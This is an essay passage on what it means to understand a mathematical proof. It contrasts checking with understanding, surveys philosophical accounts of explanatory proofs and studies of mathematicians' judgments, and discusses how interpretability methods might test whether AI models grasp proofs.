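# What would count as a model understanding a mathematical argument

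## What is the difference between checking a proof and understanding it?

A mathematical proof establishes a statement, the theorem, by deducing it from statements that mathematicians already accept. A reader can check a proof by confirming that every step follows from what came before. Mathematicians have long observed that a reader can check a whole proof this way and still not understand it, and philosophers of mathematics have tried to work out what such a reader lacks.

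Until recently, the question of whether someone who checks a proof also understands it was only about people. In 2026 AI models began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so we can now ask whether a model that produces a correct proof, or reads one and finds no error, understands it. Researchers can record and alter the computation inside a model while it works, which gives them evidence they mostly can't get from people. A philosophical account of understanding might therefore, with some care, be turned into a test of whether a model understands a proof.

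### Proofs and derivations

A derivation is a sequence of steps, each following from earlier ones by accepted rules, that ends in the theorem. Published proofs rarely spell out every step. Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, treat a written proof as a description of a sequence of inferences, which a reader with the right background can carry out and so come to know the theorem. The author leaves out whatever such a reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer does the checking, and one of the main tools is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in a form a computer can check.

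In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) uses "the standard view" for the claim that an informal proof is correct if and only if it properly warrants the existence of a formal derivation. But formal derivations can be enormously long, and a single error ruins them, so it is hard to see how reading ten pages of ordinary prose could make anyone confident that one exists. Avigad answers that mathematicians get this confidence from understanding the proof, not from any formal checking. If he is right, then for most of the history of mathematics, understanding was part of how people knew that theorems were true, as well as something they enjoyed once they knew.

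In a classic statement of the difference, Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that for some people, understanding a proof means examining its syllogisms in turn and finding each correct. Most people, he said, also want to know why the syllogisms "are linked together in one order rather than in another", and do not think they have understood as long as the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice". Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, similarly remarked in 1950 that a reader who has only verified the deductions one by one, without trying to see which ideas led to this chain in preference to every other, has not really understood the proof.

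In both remarks, the dissatisfied reader accepts every step but wants to know why the author chose it. The remarks are limited evidence because they report what mathematicians feel. Poincaré also concedes that some readers are content with checking, so one could reply that wanting more is a matter of taste. Avigad gives an argument that relies less on introspection. Mathematicians keep publishing new proofs of theorems that have already been proved, and most of that work would be pointless if a proof served only to establish truth. Avigad also cites the mathematician William Thurston on the four-color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a massive computation. The proof was controversial, but Thurston thought that few of its critics doubted the result and that they wanted a proof people could understand.

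### A product of two sums of two squares

A small theorem that Avigad uses illustrates the complaint. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, then so is their product. For example, 5 is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7².

**Theorem.** If each of two integers x and y is a sum of two integer squares, then so is xy.

The quickest proof expands brackets. Suppose x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then

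xy = (a² + b²)(c² + d²)

= a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, the two brackets in the last line are 6 − 2 = 4 and 4 + 3 = 7, which gives 65 = 4² + 7². Anyone who remembers school algebra can check every line. But the third line is a good example of what Poincaré meant by caprice, because it subtracts 2abcd and adds it back for no visible reason except that it works.

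The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is a square root of −1. The two square roots of −1, i and −i, are interchangeable in addition and multiplication, so a correct calculation stays correct if i is replaced by −i throughout. This replacement turns a + bi into its conjugate, a − bi. We write α* for the conjugate of α. Because the replacement preserves multiplication, (αβ)* = α*β*.

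Define the norm of α as N(α) = αα*. For α = a + bi,

N(α) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − i²b² = a² + b².

So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, because the factors can change places:

N(αβ) = (αβ)(αβ)* = αβα*β* = (αα*)(ββ*) = N(α)N(β).

The theorem now has a one-line proof. If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares. In the numerical case, α = 2 + i has norm 5 and β = 3 + 2i has norm 13. Their product is 6 + 4i + 3i + 2i² = 4 + 7i, and its norm is 16 + 49 = 65.

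The norm proof seems to explain the odd step. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the two mysterious brackets are the real and imaginary parts of the product. The proof also explains why 65 is a sum of two squares in another way, 8² + 1², which Diophantus had already recorded. Replacing 3 + 2i with its conjugate 3 − 2i, which has the same norm, changes the product to 8 − i. A reader of the expansion proof could find this too, by adding 2abcd in the first group and subtracting it in the second, but would have no particular reason to try.

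The argument also carries over to other cases. The only property of i it uses is that swapping i for −i preserves sums and products. The same holds for a square root of −2, so the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². A reader of the norm proof also has some idea where the argument might fail. Sums of three squares have no such number system, and the analogous claim is false, since 3 and 5 are each sums of three squares (5 = 2² + 1² + 0²) but 15 is not.

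A skeptic can answer that the two proofs are the same. Written out in terms of a, b, c and d, N(αβ) = N(α)N(β) is the identity that the expansion proof ends with. On this view, the Gaussian integers provide better notation but require more theory. Avigad reports that the norm proof typically produces an "aha moment", even a warm feeling in experts, but a feeling alone would not refute the skeptic. A reader's later ability to find 8² + 1² without a search, or to guess the result about a² + 2b², is better evidence, and an observer could test for it.

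### Three things that are easy to confuse

People use the word "understanding" loosely for at least three things here, and an experiment on a model could be about any of them.

An explanatory proof shows why its theorem is true as well as that it is true. Being explanatory is a property of the proof. Mark Steiner drew this distinction and began a long debate among philosophers about what makes a proof explanatory.

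A reader understands a proof when they grasp how and why it works, beyond knowing that each step is valid. Poincaré and Bourbaki discussed this kind of understanding. Hamami and Morris identify it with the ability to reconstruct the plan behind the proof, and Avigad identifies it with a set of abilities.

A reader can also understand why the theorem holds. This is an understanding of the mathematical fact, and it does not require the reader to have any particular text in mind.

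The three do not always occur together. A student can understand the expansion proof completely (multiply out, then regroup the four terms into two squares using a quantity that cancels) and still only be able to repeat the calculation when asked why products of sums of two squares behave this way. A student who has just learned about complex numbers may check every line of the norm proof, which is explanatory, without seeing the point of any of them. Someone else may know that multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their distances from zero, notice that the product of two Gaussian integers is a Gaussian integer, and see at once why the theorem must hold, without having read either proof.

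Understanding a proof and understanding why its theorem is true usually occur together in practice, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. Hamami and Morris observe that understanding a proof is most often a precondition for understanding why the theorem is true, and a means to it. The exceptions matter when designing a test. If researchers showed that a model tracks the goals and subgoals of the expansion proof, that would bear on whether it understands the proof, but would be little evidence that it grasps why the theorem holds, since a person can follow that plan perfectly and not know why.

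### Why correct proofs no longer settle the matter

In the middle of 2025, the most prominent result in AI mathematics was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. By December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, described the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. In October, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were fully solved and that special cases were solved in another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples; most were general arguments. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at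 Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge had used the company's model Claude to find the proof.

That last proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, separates checking from understanding more sharply than any earlier case. Within a day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports a separate check. Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each inference, accepted all 175,187 files, and a second kernel found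 no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend.

Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. On November 22 the draft was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements, but it proved none of them outright. The explanation had barely begun, although checking the proof had taken about a day. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument must give humans insight to count as a proof at all.

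If Avigad is right that mathematicians used to trust proofs because they understood them, Lean has removed that reason for wanting to understand them, but others remain. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they could use them to do all sorts of new things, and adds that the alternative is to leave the understanding and applying to AI models too. That alternative assumes that models can understand the ideas, which correct proofs alone do not establish. A program that tried every possible derivation in order of length would eventually prove any provable theorem, but hardly anyone would say it understood the proofs.

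No real system works that way, because the number of possible steps grows far too fast. Avigad argues that understanding is what lets a mathematician find a way through them. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, also points out that nobody can solve these problems by brute force, and describes AI systems that propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims and abandon dead ends. This is decent evidence that something inside the models guides the search, but it doesn't show what that something is, or whether it resembles what the reader of the norm proof has and the line-by-line checker lacks.

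### What researchers can observe inside a model

A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple numerical operations, trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing each input, so they change with the input.

A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that represents some property of the input or the upcoming output. If the activations are treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is a line through that space, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the property is present. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet,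 a model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in different languages and in pictures.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. For example, they could train a probe to use the activations at a number such as 65 to predict whether that number is a sum of two squares. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but the model might not use it.

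Researchers need to intervene to find out whether a model uses a feature, which means deliberately changing the activations to see how the output changes. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge. It even named the bridge when asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out one identifiable computation. Beckmann and Queloz reserve their highest grade of machine understanding for models in which a circuit has replaced a collection of memorized facts. For sums of squares, such a model would find 65 = 4² + 7² by multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i, instead of retrieving it from thousands of stored entries.

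## What makes one proof explain a theorem when another only establishes it?

Many readers who compare the two proofs about sums of two squares feel that only the norm proof explains the result. That feeling gives researchers little to look for inside a model, so it would help to know which property of the norm proof produces it. The philosophers Mark Steiner, Philip Kitcher and Marc Lange have each proposed an answer, but their answers sometimes conflict on which proofs explain.

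### A property on which the result depends

Philosophers often argue about the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

One proof uses induction, which establishes a claim for the number 1 and then shows that whenever the claim holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1. The formula holds for 1, because 1 · 2/2 = 1. If it holds for n, then adding the next number gives

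n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is the formula for n + 1. So the formula holds for every n.

The pairing proof writes the sum S forwards and then backwards:

S = 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

S = n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

To find S = 1 + 2 + … + n by pairing, we write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns, so 2S = n(n + 1). This proof produces the formula, and a reader can see where each part of it comes from, whereas the induction proof only helps someone who has already guessed the formula.

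*The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* (Hafner and Mancosu, 2005) describes Steiner's 1978 account. Steiner began with the idea that we explain how a thing behaves by deducing the behavior from its nature. He used characterizing properties rather than essential ones, which are no use here because every mathematical truth is necessary. A characterizing property singles out an object in the theorem from related objects. In an explanatory proof, the reader can see that the result depends on this property, so that the theorem fails if we substitute a different object. Varying the property must also yield related theorems with similar proofs.

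Steiner's example is a proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b, so that a² = 2b². Every whole number breaks down into primes in exactly one way, and in a square each prime appears an even number of times. So the prime 2 appears an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b², which is impossible if they are equal. The characterizing property is the way 2 breaks down into primes. The argument still works if we replace 2 with 3 or 12, but it fails for 4, as it should, because √4 is a whole number. In general, the square root of a whole number is either whole or irrational.

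The pairing proof fits the account fairly well if we take the symmetry of the sum as the characterizing property. For the first n odd numbers, every column adds up to 2n, so the total is n². For the squares 1, 4 and 9, the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10, so the argument fails. Steiner denied that the induction proof explains the formula. Induction characterizes the set of all natural numbers, he wrote, "but this set is not mentioned in the theorem".

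Hafner and Mancosu's counterexample is a theorem about infinite series. A series of positive numbers a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … converges if its running total approaches a finite limit. In 1835 Ernst Kummer found a test for convergence that uses a second sequence of positive numbers, B₁, B₂, B₃, …, which can be chosen freely. If Bₙ·aₙ/aₙ₊₁ − Bₙ₊₁ approaches a limit greater than zero, the series converges. Mathematicians found this freedom puzzling because the other convergence tests of this form require numbers that come from a series already known to converge.

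Fifty years later Otto Stolz gave a very short proof. The assumption implies that, from some point m onwards, Bₙaₙ − Bₙ₊₁aₙ₊₁ is at least ρaₙ₊₁, where ρ is a fixed positive number. Adding these inequalities cancels everything on the left except the first and last terms, so the total there can't exceed Bₘaₘ. The a's after that point therefore add up to at most Bₘaₘ/ρ, and the series converges.

Alfred Pringsheim thought that this argument verified the test without explaining why the B's could be arbitrary, and in 1916 he published a longer proof that he said gave the true reason. If the series formed by the reciprocals of the B's converges, the B's are of the familiar kind and the older test applies. If it diverges, Pringsheim shows how to convert the B's into numbers of that kind, so the older test applies again. The B's can be arbitrary because every choice leads back to the older test.

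Steiner's account can't accommodate this proof, because no property singles out an arbitrary sequence. The property that Pringsheim uses (the reciprocals form a series that converges or diverges) holds of every positive sequence, much as "even or odd" holds of every whole number. Steiner could reply that it characterizes the whole set of positive sequences, but then the set of natural numbers should count too, and the induction proof would qualify as explanatory. Hafner and Mancosu show that one can vary the induction proof in the way Steiner requires. Induction that starts at 1 and goes up in steps of 2 covers the odd numbers, and it proves that the odd numbers up to k add up to (k(k + 2) + 1)/4. For k = 5 this gives 36/4 = 9, which is 1 + 3 + 5. So Steiner must either exclude a proof that Pringsheim offered as an explanation or accept the induction proof as explanatory, which he had denied.

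The counterexample depends on Pringsheim's judgment, and Hafner and Mancosu also quote another mathematician, Knopp, who said that Stolz's short proof had first made the test "fully intelligible". The two experts seem to have disagreed about whether the short proof explains, which weakens the case against Steiner a little, although Steiner would still have to deny that Pringsheim's proof explains anything. Others have tried to repair Steiner's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Weber and Verhoeven proposed in 2002 that a pair of proofs can explain why one class of objects has one property while another class has a different one. William D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, reports that most philosophers now consider Steiner's theory unpromising. It probably is unpromising as a complete definition, but it may still describe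 one common way for a proof to explain, since in both the √2 proof and the pairing proof a reader can see what happens when the object changes.

### A few patterns that prove many theorems

Steiner looked for explanatory power inside a single proof. In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, Kitcher (1989) argues that we can't judge explanations one at a time. On his account, a derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies everything we accept, and the best set uses few argument patterns to derive many conclusions.

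An argument pattern consists of a list of sentences with some words replaced by blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a description of which sentences are premises and how the others follow. The pairing proof could be written this way: "Write the sum of ___ forwards and backwards. Each column adds up to ___. So twice the sum is ___ times ___." The instructions would require the first blank to contain a list of evenly spaced numbers. The same pattern then gives the sum of the first n odd numbers, or of the multiples of 7 up to 700.

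A pattern that left everything blank would cover every argument, so Kitcher also requires patterns to be stringent, meaning they must place demanding conditions on whatever fills them. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, if its patterns are more stringent, and if there are fewer of them. Kitcher does not say how to weigh these criteria against one another, and admits that in some possible cases there may be no definite answer.

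One of Kitcher's examples comes from group theory. A group is a set with an operation, such as the integers with addition. The standard axioms require the operation to be associative, with an identity element (here 0) and an inverse for every element (here −5 for 5). From these one can prove that division, or in this case subtraction, never has two different answers. For finite groups, one can also assume that division is unique wherever it is possible and derive the identity and the inverses. Both derivations are valid, but mathematicians treat the standard axioms as more natural. Kitcher argues that this is because the derivation from the standard axioms also works for infinite groups, while the reverse derivation doesn't. For example, subtraction among the positive whole numbers is unique whenever it is possible, but they include neither 0 nor any negative numbers.

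This seems right about groups, and it suggests why the norm proof is better than the expansion proof, since the norm pattern also proves the result about numbers of the form a² + 2b². But sometimes a method proves very many theorems and mathematicians still complain that it doesn't explain them. Real closed fields are number systems that share the basic algebraic properties of the real numbers. A general theorem guarantees that certain kinds of statement are true in all these systems if they are true of the real numbers. So a mathematician can prove such a statement for the real numbers by any available means and then transfer it to the other systems. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in a 1979 book, writing that they might establish a result, "but they do not explain it, except for the special case of ...". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hafner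 and Mancosu tested Kitcher's account in 2008 on three methods of proving theorems about real closed fields, and found that its predictions contradicted mathematicians' judgments.

A defender of Kitcher could answer that transfer is not a stringent pattern, because it doesn't show how to prove the statement for the real numbers. Kitcher never says how much stringency counts, which makes it hard to tell whether this answer works and leaves the account's verdicts uncertain. The account also gives no direct verdict on an isolated pair of proofs. To apply it to the pairing proof and the induction proof, one would have to ask what else each pattern proves, and induction proves an enormous number of theorems. Kitcher did hold, in a 1975 paper that D'Alessandro cites, that inductive proofs typically explain.

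### A match between the proof and what is striking

Steiner and Kitcher both look for explanatory power in the mathematics alone. In the account that Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, defends, it also matters what people notice about the theorem. The clearest example starts with the keypad of a calculator:

7 8 9

4 5 6

1 2 3

Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number. The bottom row gives 123321, for example, and the left column gives 741147. The eight lines can each be typed in two directions, which makes sixteen numbers, all divisible by 37. Dividing each number by 37 proves this but leaves the result looking like a coincidence.

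The other proof begins with the fact that the three digits in any line are evenly spaced. Call them a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a

= 111111a + 12210d

= 1221(91a + 10d),

and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. For the bottom row, a = 1 and d = 1, and 1221 × 101 is indeed 123321. The proof also applies to 135531, whose digits do not form a line on the keypad, and it shows that every such number is divisible by 3 and 11 too.

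Lange argues that the algebraic proof explains the result because it matches what struck us about it, which was that all sixteen numbers share a property. The proof derives the result from something else they share, in the same way for every number. In other cases the striking feature is a symmetry. Suppose a computer picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, and we make a coin that lands heads with probability p and flip it 2000 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 2000 has the same chance, 1/2001.

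One proof writes the chance of getting r heads as an integral and then integrates by parts repeatedly, until everything involving r cancels in the last few lines. The mathematician Paul Zeitz complained that this method "magically produced" the answer. In the proof he preferred, the computer also decides each flip by picking a random number, and the coin lands heads if that number is smaller than p. Counting p, there are 2001 random numbers, and the number of heads is how many of the others are smaller than p. Since all 2001 come from the same source, p is equally likely to be in any position from smallest to largest. This symmetry in the setup explains why every number of heads is equally likely.

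Lange's account also applies to the fact that the nonreal roots of a polynomial with real coefficients come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. Algebraic manipulation can prove this, but Lange holds that the explanation is the symmetry between i and −i, which the norm proof also uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes an objection by Bueno and Vivanco, who find it unclear why this feature counts as a symmetry.

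A bigger difficulty is that people notice different things. Lange accepts that when nothing about a result stands out, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof, and gives the example of the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3, which equals 4. So whether a proof counts as explanatory can change when someone notices a new feature of the theorem. This plausibly describes how mathematicians talk, but an experimenter applying the account would have to learn what readers find striking about each theorem before labeling any of its proofs.

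### Can an induction explain anything?

Steiner rejected the induction proof of the formula for 1 + … + n as an explanation, but Kitcher's account seems to favor it. Many people share Steiner's intuition, but others don't. In 2009 Lange tried to settle the matter with an argument that D'Alessandro states clearly.

Let P(n) be the claim that the formula holds for n. Ordinary induction starts with P(1) and works upward. A proof could also start with P(5), by checking that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 = 5 · 6/2, and then work upward by adding the next number and downward by subtracting the last one. Lange says that the two proofs differ only in where they start, so if one explains the formula, the other does too. But if both do, then P(1) helps to explain why the formula holds for every number, including 5, while P(5) helps to explain why it holds for every number, including 1. Lange concludes that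 neither proof explains the formula, because this would be circular.

Alan Baker replied that the two proofs do differ. The proof from 5 needs two separate inductions, one upward and one downward, and a proof split into separate cases may explain less. If so, one can hold that only ordinary induction explains, which avoids the circularity. Miguel Hoeltje and colleagues instead deny that a general statement explains its instances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lange's argument relies on that claim to get from the formula for all numbers to the formula for 5.

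Baker's reply seems to block the argument, because Lange needs the two proofs to be equally explanatory and gives little reason to think they are. But blocking the argument does not show that inductive proofs explain. The best positive reason comes from James Robert Brown, who holds that the step from n to n + 1 is what best characterizes the natural numbers, so a proof that uses it draws on their nature. This is close to Steiner's idea, although Steiner concluded the opposite. The dispute is still open, and an experimenter who used an inductive proof as the standard example of a proof that doesn't explain would be taking sides.

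### Explanations without proofs

Steiner and the participants in the induction dispute mostly assume that a mathematical explanation is a kind of proof. D'Alessandro's *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* calls this assumption "proof chauvinism" and gives a series of counterexamples from textbooks and research papers. One uses the theorem that a whole number is a sum of two squares exactly when every prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 appears an even number of times in its factorization. In a popular book, Eli Maor states this theorem without proof and says that it explains why 12 is not a sum of two squares. The prime 3 appears an odd number of times (once) in 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.

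Here a theorem seems to explain something even though the reader never sees its proof. On Lange's view, a theorem explains one of its instances only if the theorem is not a coincidence, which requires a proof that treats all the instances alike. The explanatory power would then still come from a proof, even if nobody mentions it.

D'Alessandro objects that mathematicians also say what an unproved statement would explain if it were true. In 1943 Hadwiger proposed a general conjecture about coloring networks that has the four-color theorem as a special case. Paul Seymour wrote in 2016, when the conjecture was still open, that we would like to know the "real" reason for the four-color theorem, and he presented the conjecture as a candidate. No one knew then whether a proof would treat all the conjecture's cases alike. D'Alessandro adds that if a proof did not, nobody would change their mind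 about the conjecture's explanatory value.

That last claim is a guess. If the only proof of Hadwiger's conjecture consisted of millions of unrelated cases, some mathematicians might well say that they still didn't know the real reason for the four-color theorem. But D'Alessandro also gives examples that Lange's answer doesn't cover, where the explaining fact is not a generalization of what it explains. If some explanations work this way, a model could grasp why a theorem holds without representing any particular proof of it. An experiment that only compared proofs would miss such understanding.

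### Is there a distinction at all?

Some philosophers doubt that explanatory proofs form a real category. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that proofs aren't objectively explanatory or unexplanatory, and that whether a proof explains depends on the context. They discuss a standard proof of the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function can't get from a negative value to a positive one without passing through zero. They found it hard to see how someone could understand that proof "and yet ask why the theorem is true".

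Resnik and Kushner may be right about that proof, but their claim doesn't hold in general, since a student can understand the expansion proof and still ask why its result is true. They could reply that the student only wants a different kind of information, and that calling one kind "the explanation" reflects the student's interests. That reply is harder to refute, and Lange's account concedes part of it, since what strikes people about a theorem may well vary with their interests. The mathematician Gale also denied the distinction, though Lange notes that he later changed his mind.

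The skeptical position would be easier to defend if mathematicians rarely talked about explanation or disagreed about which proofs explain. Resnik and Kushner claimed that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining, while Steiner had said that they routinely distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that merely demonstrate. Researchers have now collected some evidence on both points.

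### How often mathematicians talk about explanation

*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a 2019 study that counted explanatory words and phrases in every mathematics paper posted to the preprint server arXiv in the first eight months of 2009. Mathematicians described themselves as explaining mathematics, but about half as often as physicists described themselves as explaining things in physics papers. Such counts can mislead, because authors may "explain" a notation rather than why a theorem is true, or give "the real reason" for a theorem without using the word "explain".

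D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, tried to get around this by having a language model read the papers. He gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a random sample of 5,000 mathematics papers in 200 batches of 25. The instructions described mathematical explanation at length and included about 5,000 words from an encyclopedia article on it. The first pass flagged far too many passages, so he had the model filter its own results, which left roughly 1,250 passages from 735 papers. By his estimate, about a fifth of these clearly concern why a result is true, another fifth don't, and the remaining three fifths are borderline. That would mean about 3% of papers contain a clear claim about explanation, and about 12% at least a borderline one.

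These percentages rest on one philosopher's reading of the output, and nobody measured how many passages the model missed. They are probably good enough to show that explanation comes up in research papers, though not constantly, and that philosophers didn't invent it. The rates did not differ much between fields. Combinatorics contributed somewhat more passages than its share of the sample would predict, and probability and statistics somewhat fewer. Logic contributed the most, but the sample had fewer than 100 logic papers. A survey of published papers can't show whether two mathematicians would agree about the same proof, because they usually write about different ones.

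### How far mathematicians agree

In an early study of whether mathematicians agree about proofs, published in 2016, Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein had 112 mathematicians rate one proof against 20 adjectives and found no sign of strong agreement. However, "explanatory" was not one of the adjectives. The task was also hard, because people are worse at rating one thing on a scale than at comparing two.

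Mejía Ramos and colleagues therefore asked for comparisons. They took nine arguments for the same small result from a book by Philip Ording:

If x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4.

The participants were 38 research mathematicians, 16 at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University. Each saw 20 random pairs of arguments and from each pair chose the argument that better explained why the result holds, which gave 760 choices. They were told to ignore how any particular audience might receive the arguments.

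The researchers then scored the arguments so that the chance of a mathematician preferring an argument with score s to one with score t is eˢ/(eˢ + eᵗ). This chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%.

| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Elementary: rearranges and factors the equation, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line: states the factorization | 1.23 |
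| Substitution: replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction: assumes a third solution and derives 1 = 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive: shows that no other x satisfies the equation | 0.56 |
| Two-column: the elementary argument in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Visual: reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental: finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random halves, calculated scores for each half, and correlated the two sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that both halves gave the same relative scores. The average correlation was 0.947. The scores from Auckland and Rutgers correlated at 0.909, and those of pure and applied mathematicians at 0.957. These correlations are strong evidence that mathematicians share some standard when they make these comparisons, rather than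 judging arbitrarily.

It is less clear that the standard is explanation. The two-column argument contains the same mathematics as the elementary one, with more detail and a different layout. Yet the scores imply that a mathematician would prefer the elementary version about 85% of the time. So the participants were probably judging, at least partly, how easy an argument is to take in, even though they were told not to think about an audience. They also had to choose one argument from each pair, even if they thought neither explained anything.

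The rankings do not fit some common philosophical claims, either. Many philosophers use pictures as examples of explanatory proof, but the visual argument came second to last. Proofs by contradiction have had a bad reputation since at least 1662, when Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole wrote in the *Port-Royal Logic* that such proofs compel agreement without satisfying the understanding. The one in this study came fourth. The study included only one example of each kind, so its results are weak evidence about pictures or contradiction in general. Lange's account faces a related problem, because the mathematicians could say which arguments explained the equation better even though nothing about it seems especially striking.

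The correlation of 0.947 also measures agreement between groups, and individuals agree less. Based on the scores in the table, two mathematicians comparing the elementary and one-line arguments would make the same choice only about half the time, which is what chance would produce. They would agree about three times in four on the elementary and two-column arguments. The two arguments at the bottom of the table, which some people would not count as proofs, probably raise the correlation too, because almost everyone ranked them low.

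For an experiment on a model, researchers would want matched proofs, meaning two correct proofs of the same theorem that are similar in length and vocabulary, where people judge only one explanatory. Mathematicians agree enough to label such pairs if a panel compares the proofs and the researchers keep only the pairs with a clear winner. If 85% of mathematicians prefer one proof, a panel of fifteen will almost always prefer it too. If only 57% prefer it, as the scores predict for the elementary and one-line arguments, about three panels in ten would choose the other proof. One philosopher's opinion is a much weaker basis for a label, as the disagreements over induction and Kummer's test suggest.

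The panel would also have to judge the exact texts that the model will read, because a change of layout can move a proof from first place to sixth. The study covered only one equation from school algebra, not the pairing proof or the calculator numbers. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suggest that agreement may be lower for harder or more specialized proofs, if explanatory value depends partly on what a reader already knows.

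## What can a reader who understands a proof do?

Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the explanatory value of a proof depends partly on what its reader already knows. If so, it makes sense to study readers as well as proofs. Avigad's ability-based account and Hamami and Morris's plan-based account would usually agree on whether a reader understands a proof. Their differences are easiest to see with a proof that a reader can check in a few minutes but still finds mysterious.

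### A proof in one sentence

The primes 5, 13, 17 and 29 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so they have the form 4k + 1. Each is also a sum of two squares. For example, 17 = 4² + 1² and 29 = 5² + 2². In *A One-Sentence Proof*, Zagier (1990) showed that every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares, condensing an argument that Roger Heath-Brown had found in 1971.

The proof uses involutions. An involution on a set is a rule that sends each member to a member of the same set, such that applying the rule twice returns each member to itself. It therefore sorts the set into pairs, apart from any members it sends to themselves, which are called fixed points. Any involution on a finite set with an odd number of members must have at least one fixed point, because an odd number of things can't all pair off.

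For a prime p = 4k + 1, let S be the set of triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = p. Zagier's involution on S sends (x, y, z) to

(x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x < y − z,

(2y − x, y, x − y + z) if y − z < x < 2y,

(x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x > 2y.

Its only fixed point is (1, 1, k), so S has an odd number of triples. Swapping y and z is another involution on S, so it must also have a fixed point, a triple with y = z. Then p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)².

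For p = 13, S contains only three triples:

| Triple | Where the three-case rule sends it | Where swapping y and z sends it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 1) |
| (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| (3, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |

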